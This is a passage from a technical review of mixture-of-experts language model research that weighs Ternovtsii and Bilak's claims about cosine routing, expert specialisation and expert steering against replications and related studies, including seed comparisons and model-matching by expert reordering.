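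Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, examined what the other experts add. For each expert, they fitted a 128-dimensional space to the token vectors that the router sends it. In six models, these spaces were about as far from each other as each expert's space was from local groups of its own tokens. The experts therefore don't divide the token vectors into clearly separate sets of directions, but they aren't interchangeable either. A route through other experts, matched for load, left between 1.01 and 1.90 times as much of a token's vector unexplained as the token's actual route did.

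They then tested whether selected experts complement each other. Write $\rho(P)$ for the share of a token vector's squared length that lies outside the combined spaces of a set of experts $P$. The novelty of a further expert $c$ is the fraction of this remainder that it explains:

$$q(c \mid P) = \frac{\rho(P) - \rho(P \cup \{c\})}{\rho(P)}.$$

Let $s$ be the next expert that the router selected, $r$ the best-scoring expert it left out, $S$ the experts ranked above $s$, and $W$ a matched set of other experts. The test asks whether $s$ has a larger advantage over $r$ in its actual company than in other company:

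$$D = \big[q(s \mid S) - q(r \mid S)\big] - \big[q(s \mid W) - q(r \mid W)\big].$$

If $s$ and $r$ explain 6% and 4% of the remainder after $S$, but 20% and 13% after $W$, then $D$ is (6 − 4) − (20 − 13) = −5 percentage points. In all 39 comparisons across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the selected expert had the advantage but $D$ was negative. The router selects experts that individually suit the token and overlap in what they cover, rather than experts that each cover a different part of it.

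This analysis describes the vectors entering the experts, but experts with similar inputs may still compute different things. Tian and colleagues therefore also froze the routes and added the selected experts back one at a time. Adding the next expert improved prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second-ranked expert lowered the loss by 0.091, and the eighth lowered it by 0.003.

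In seven of nine layers across the three models, replacing the top expert did more harm than replacing all the later ones together. The exceptions were OLMoE's middle and last layers, where replacing the seven later experts did more harm, by 0.085 in the last. Controlling only the top expert in those two layers therefore leaves a large part of each layer's contribution untouched.

A small training experiment also favoured using more than one expert. Models that selected two of eight experts had a validation loss 0.10 lower than models that selected one of four experts twice as wide, and the result held for all three seeds. The number of experts and their width changed together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of selecting a second expert.

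### What bears on the small-model claims

The studies act on different units, and only some of them test anything that Ternovtsii and Bilak claimed.

| Study | What it acts on | Compared with | Nearest test in ST-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Thousands of experts, switched off | Experts for other domains | Suppression |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Experts linked to a behaviour, on or off | The unsteered model | Steering and suppression |
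| Athmaram and colleagues | One expert in each of many layers, forced on | Random and matched experts | Steering |
| Engmann and colleagues | One expert at one token, removed | Another expert at the same token | Knockout |
| Tian and colleagues | Parts of a fixed route | Other experts, or fewer | None |

The path experiments show that forcing experts can steer a large model towards a concept, but only for a few concepts and with little effect on the text. The measure was the probability of concept words, as in Ternovtsii and Bilak's work. The experiments intervened on many layers together, so they don't establish that one expert is enough to steer the model.

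Removing one religion expert from Qwen3 had no reliable selective effect, whereas removing whole groups of experts from MONET did. This fits the idea that redundancy explains Ternovtsii and Bilak's weak suppression results. But the two models differ in almost every respect, so the number of experts removed may not explain the different results.

MONET is also the larger model closest in design to ST-MoE, since both use many very small experts. Its selective performance losses support the view that finer experts are easier to control separately, but they don't support cosine routing, because MONET's router uses dot products. SteerMoE's results resemble the small-model claims but don't test them, because a behaviour can change even if nobody knows what the experts behind it represent. The geometry that Tian and colleagues measured also differs, because they fitted it to the tokens each expert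 receives rather than reading it from centroids.

Rewriting has almost no counterpart in larger models. The closest is the edit to the face classifier, which corrected an image model's output for particular combinations of experts. None of these experiments replaced the output of a language model's expert while leaving its routing unchanged.

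## Replication across seeds, datasets, scales and research groups

The interventions on larger models resemble the ST-MoE tests, but none repeats any of those tests. A replication would apply the same method to a new training run, new text or a larger version of the model to test whether the original result was a fluke. A similar result from another method suggests that an idea applies more widely, but it can't confirm the original figures, and a failure can't refute them. For example, the failure to steer Qwen3 reliably towards time words could come from its different router, its larger experts or the way Athmaram and colleagues chose their targets.

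| Claim | New seeds | New text | Same method, larger model | Similar findings by other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-routed designs reach similar perplexity | Five designs, three seeds each | Two designs, three seeds each | None reported | Results on both sides |
| Cosine and linear routers specialise about equally | Three seeds each | One seed each | None reported | None covered here |
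| Routers separate function words from content words | One seed | None reported | None reported | Token and grammar patterns in several models |
| Write vectors give readable labels | Partial overlap between two seeds | None reported | None reported | Labels for full-sized experts |
| Steering towards an expert raises its words | One seed | None reported | None reported | Works for a few concepts |
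| Blocking an expert lowers its words | One seed | None reported | None reported | Selective for large groups, not for one expert |
| Rewriting an expert lowers its old words | One seed | None reported | None reported | No close counterpart |
| Centroids alone reveal functions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

### New text

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained versions of both their models on OpenWebText. For SRA, they sampled 106,000 documents, which gave about as many training sequences as WikiText-103. They built a new vocabulary and trained a cosine-routed and a linear-routed model, with one seed each. Again, the cosine router had slightly lower perplexity (44.88 against 45.44), the linear router scored higher on Internal Cohesion (0.238 against 0.212), and External Purity was nearly equal (0.332 and 0.327). Neither model had dead experts.

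They take this as further evidence that the training recipe, not the router, drives specialisation. But both models used the same schedule, which started with two experts per token. The runs therefore support the claim that the router matters little, but they do not test the claim about the schedule on new text.

The ST-MoE replication was stronger. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the Wide and Deep versions with three seeds each on 507 million tokens of OpenWebText. Perplexity averaged 34.25 for Wide and 34.22 for Deep, whereas on WikiText-103 Wide's had been 0.43 lower. If each run counts as one observation, the published standard deviations give a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.31 to +0.37 for the OpenWebText difference (Wide minus Deep). This interval accounts for variation between training runs and is well within the one-point margin.

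The similarity between Wide and Deep is therefore the best-replicated result in this work. It also held approximately when each expert had 16 neurons instead of one, with averages of 37.72 for Wide and 38.27 for Deep. The OpenWebText test didn't include the other three cosine designs or the linear, frozen or hashed routers. The evidence for the linear router's lead in perplexity still comes from only one run on one collection of text.

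Similar perplexity didn't guarantee similar performance on other tasks. Ternovtsii and Bilak gave three of the cosine designs three multiple-choice tests and compared each pair of designs on each test. Only one of the nine comparisons met their standard for equivalence, a margin of two percentage points. Wide, the design with the lowest perplexity, did worst on two of the tests. All the models scored close to chance, however, so these tests are a poor guide to which design is better.

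Other groups' work partly supports the idea that routing design matters little. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite a study of sparse attention in which frozen random gates came within 2.2% of learned ones in a small model and matched them at 1.7 billion parameters. They also cite two studies that found evidence against the idea. In one, on image generation, routing mattered a great deal. In the other, on mathematical reasoning, sending tokens through a chain of experts helped.

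Ternovtsii and Bilak tested steering, blocking and rewriting on models trained on WikiText-103, but did not repeat the tests across seeds. Neither set of OpenWebText runs included these interventions. The two researchers could have repeated the tests without training new models, because they already had 15 cosine-routed models trained on WikiText-103 and six trained on OpenWebText. They would first have had to find a temporal expert in each model, since a new seed gives every expert a new number and position.

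### Whether the same experts form twice

Ternovtsii and Bilak did check whether two seeds produce similar experts. For each expert in one model, they listed the 20 words its write vector promotes most, then looked for the most similar list among 1,024 experts in the other model. The best matches had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.15 in Wide and 0.13 in Deep. Two lists of 20 that share $o$ words have a similarity of

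$$J = \frac{o}{40 - o},$$

so 0.15 means that about five of the 20 words matched.

They describe this as about 500 times the random level, but their baseline is the average similarity of two random lists, while the observed figure is the best of 1,024 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 32,000, two random lists share $20 \times 20 / 32{,}000 = 0.0125$ words on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.0003. Among 1,024 random lists, about 13 would share at least one word with a given expert's list, so the best match would almost always share one word and occasionally two. One shared word gives a similarity of $1/39$, or about 0.026, and the occasional second word raises the average best match to about 0.027.

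By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the overlap is about five times the random level, not 500 times. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that every word is equally likely to appear in a list. For example, the catch-all experts for common tokens could match across seeds without sharing any interesting function. A better baseline would decode random vectors in place of the write vectors.

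The average also doesn't show how many experts recur. If 15% of them shared 15 words with a counterpart and the rest shared two or three, the average would be about 0.15, and that would mean a small set of specialists forms reliably. The average would be about the same if every expert shared about five words, but then few would have a close counterpart. Ternovtsii and Bilak report only averages, and they don't say whether the experts they steered had counterparts in the second model.

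Ternovtsii and Bilak compare their experts with sparse autoencoders and say a weakness of the autoencoders is that only 30–40% of features recur between training runs. They give no comparable percentage for their experts, so it isn't clear that experts are any more repeatable.

The two models' write vectors matched no better than chance. The average best match had an absolute cosine of 0.107, compared with an expected 0.116 for random vectors, or about 0.107 by a more exact estimate. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the two models implement overlapping functions through "entirely different weight parameterizations".

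This comparison can't establish that, because separately trained models may use different coordinates for the same information. Suppose one model has an expert with the write vector $(0, 2)$ and represents "before" as $(0.1, 0.9)$ in its unembedding matrix. A second model might have the same two coordinates in reverse order, with the write vector $(2, 0)$ and "before" at $(0.9, 0.1)$. Both experts raise the score of "before" by 1.8 in the same way, yet the cosine between their write vectors is zero. Researchers would have to align the two models' coordinates before a low cosine could show that their experts work differently.

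### Matching models by reordering experts

Experts may also appear in a different order in each model. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, studied whether separately trained mixture models match once their experts are reordered. Renumbering the experts together with their router vectors doesn't change a layer's output. Adding the same vector to every router vector doesn't change it either, because this shifts all of a token's scores equally and softmax depends only on the differences between them. Tran and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases and changes inside the experts, these are the only changes that preserve the output with a linear router. With a cosine router, renumbering still preserves the output, but adding a vector to every centroid doesn't, because it changes the angles between the centroids and the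 token.

They then tested whether two models could be blended. For models with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and a loss function $L$, the loss barrier is

$$B = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[L\big(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B\big) - tL(\theta_A) - (1-t)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

If the barrier is close to zero, every blend performs about as well as the originals. The order of the experts matters when models are blended. For example, if each model had one expert that writes $(0, 2)$ and another that writes $(4, 0)$, but in opposite orders, an equal blend would produce two identical experts that write $(2, 1)$ and lose both original functions. Reordering one model's experts to match the other's before blending would preserve both functions.

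Tran and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses the weights to find a suitable order. They report low barriers for models that use all their experts, select a few, or include shared experts. This suggests that training can reach matching solutions, but its relevance to ST-MoE depends on how much the paired models had in common from the start. Unlike models trained from different random starting weights, two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint already share a coordinate system and many similar weights. A low barrier also doesn't show whether the matched experts handle the same meanings.

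Ternovtsii and Bilak say their results extend this convergence to models with different routing designs. But they compared perplexities and did not measure the barrier between designs. Two models can have the same perplexity even if every blend of them performs badly.

### What changed between versions of the SRA study

Ternovtsii published the first version of the SRA study in September 2025. In March 2026, he and Bilak released a revision that withdrew or weakened several of the original main claims.

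| Subject | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Cosine router slightly better | Order depends on the schedule |
| Dead experts | 1.0% with cosine, 14.8% with linear | 0–6% with cosine, 0–5% with linear |
| Specialisation | Coherent with cosine, noisy with linear | No significant difference between routers |
| Main cause | Cosine routing and a loss that separates anchors | The training recipe |
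| Control of output | A likely benefit of coherent experts | A research direction that needs dedicated tests |

The extra seeds only partly explain these changes, because the training setup also differed. The first version compared one run of each router, with 128 experts per layer. The later comparison used 256 smaller experts, a different balancing penalty and a different schedule. The original gap in dead experts may have been real under the old recipe and disappeared because the new recipe fixed the linear router's problem. The claim about coherent and noisy experts had weaker support, and the judges' later census didn't confirm it.

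The first version also called it essential to start with one expert per token. Its results support this only for keeping experts in use. A model that selected two experts per token throughout left 34.4% of its experts dead, but its perplexity was 12.97, better than the 13.41 of the model that started with one.

The revision added a claim that cosine routing makes specialisation more stable across seeds, but the evidence is mixed. On the schedule that started with one expert, the standard deviation of Internal Cohesion was 0.004 for the cosine router and 0.011 for the linear one. With three runs each, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 23% of the time if the two routers were equally stable and the scores were normally distributed. The difference was larger for External Purity (0.001 against 0.009), but the mutual information between tokens and experts had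 a standard deviation of 0.006 for both routers.

### Larger models from the same group

In April 2026, Ternovtsii and Bilak described a version of ST-MoE with 1.2 billion parameters as "in preparation". The following month, in *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026), they reported runs at about that scale, but for a different architecture, whose router chooses among narrow transformer blocks, each with its own attention and feed-forward network. The largest version has 2.08 billion parameters and uses 0.61 billion per token. They compared it with two ordinary dense models, so these runs can't show whether single-neuron experts remain readable or steerable at that size.

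The new paper gives a reason to doubt that single-neuron experts will scale well. Ternovtsii and Bilak report a perplexity of 47.51 for a model with 65,536 single-neuron experts, and 12.55 for a model with the same number of parameters but 256 experts of 256 neurons each. Part of this gap could come from other differences, such as how many neurons each model used per token. On WikiText-103, their new design with ordinary feed-forward networks in its blocks had an average perplexity of 30.95, compared with 33.93 for ST-MoE.

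It also gives a reason for caution about results from WikiText-103 alone. The new design did worse than a dense model there (30.95 against 30.26), but better on 15 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks (6.49 against 6.65). Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the reversal to the amount of fresh text, since training on WikiText-103 repeats the same articles about eight times. ST-MoE's training repeated them about 14 times, and all the steering results come from models trained that way.

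Perplexities for similar models can differ between the group's papers. A dense model with 84.7 million parameters scored 29.36 on WikiText-103 in the April paper and 30.26 in the May paper, which used shorter sequences and about half as much training. That difference is nearly as large as the margin used to judge the cosine designs equivalent.

### Code, checkpoints and outside groups

Ternovtsii and Bilak's revised SRA paper gives public links to its code, training settings and experiment logs, and to trained checkpoints from all its multi-seed and OpenWebText runs, so others can recheck the comparison between routers without training new models. Ternovtsii and Bilak also promised to release code and checkpoints for ST-MoE, the model used in the steering tests, "upon publication". Whether they have done so is unconfirmed.

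It is also unclear whether any outside group has repeated the steering tests. Training should not be a serious obstacle, since the main ST-MoE runs took seven to nine hours each on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and the paper lists the model's dimensions and training settings. A group could train several seeds, choose a target expert in each by a rule fixed in advance, and apply the published steering formula to the same prompts. Reporting every seed, including any without a clear temporal expert, would show how often the method works as well as how strong its effect can be.
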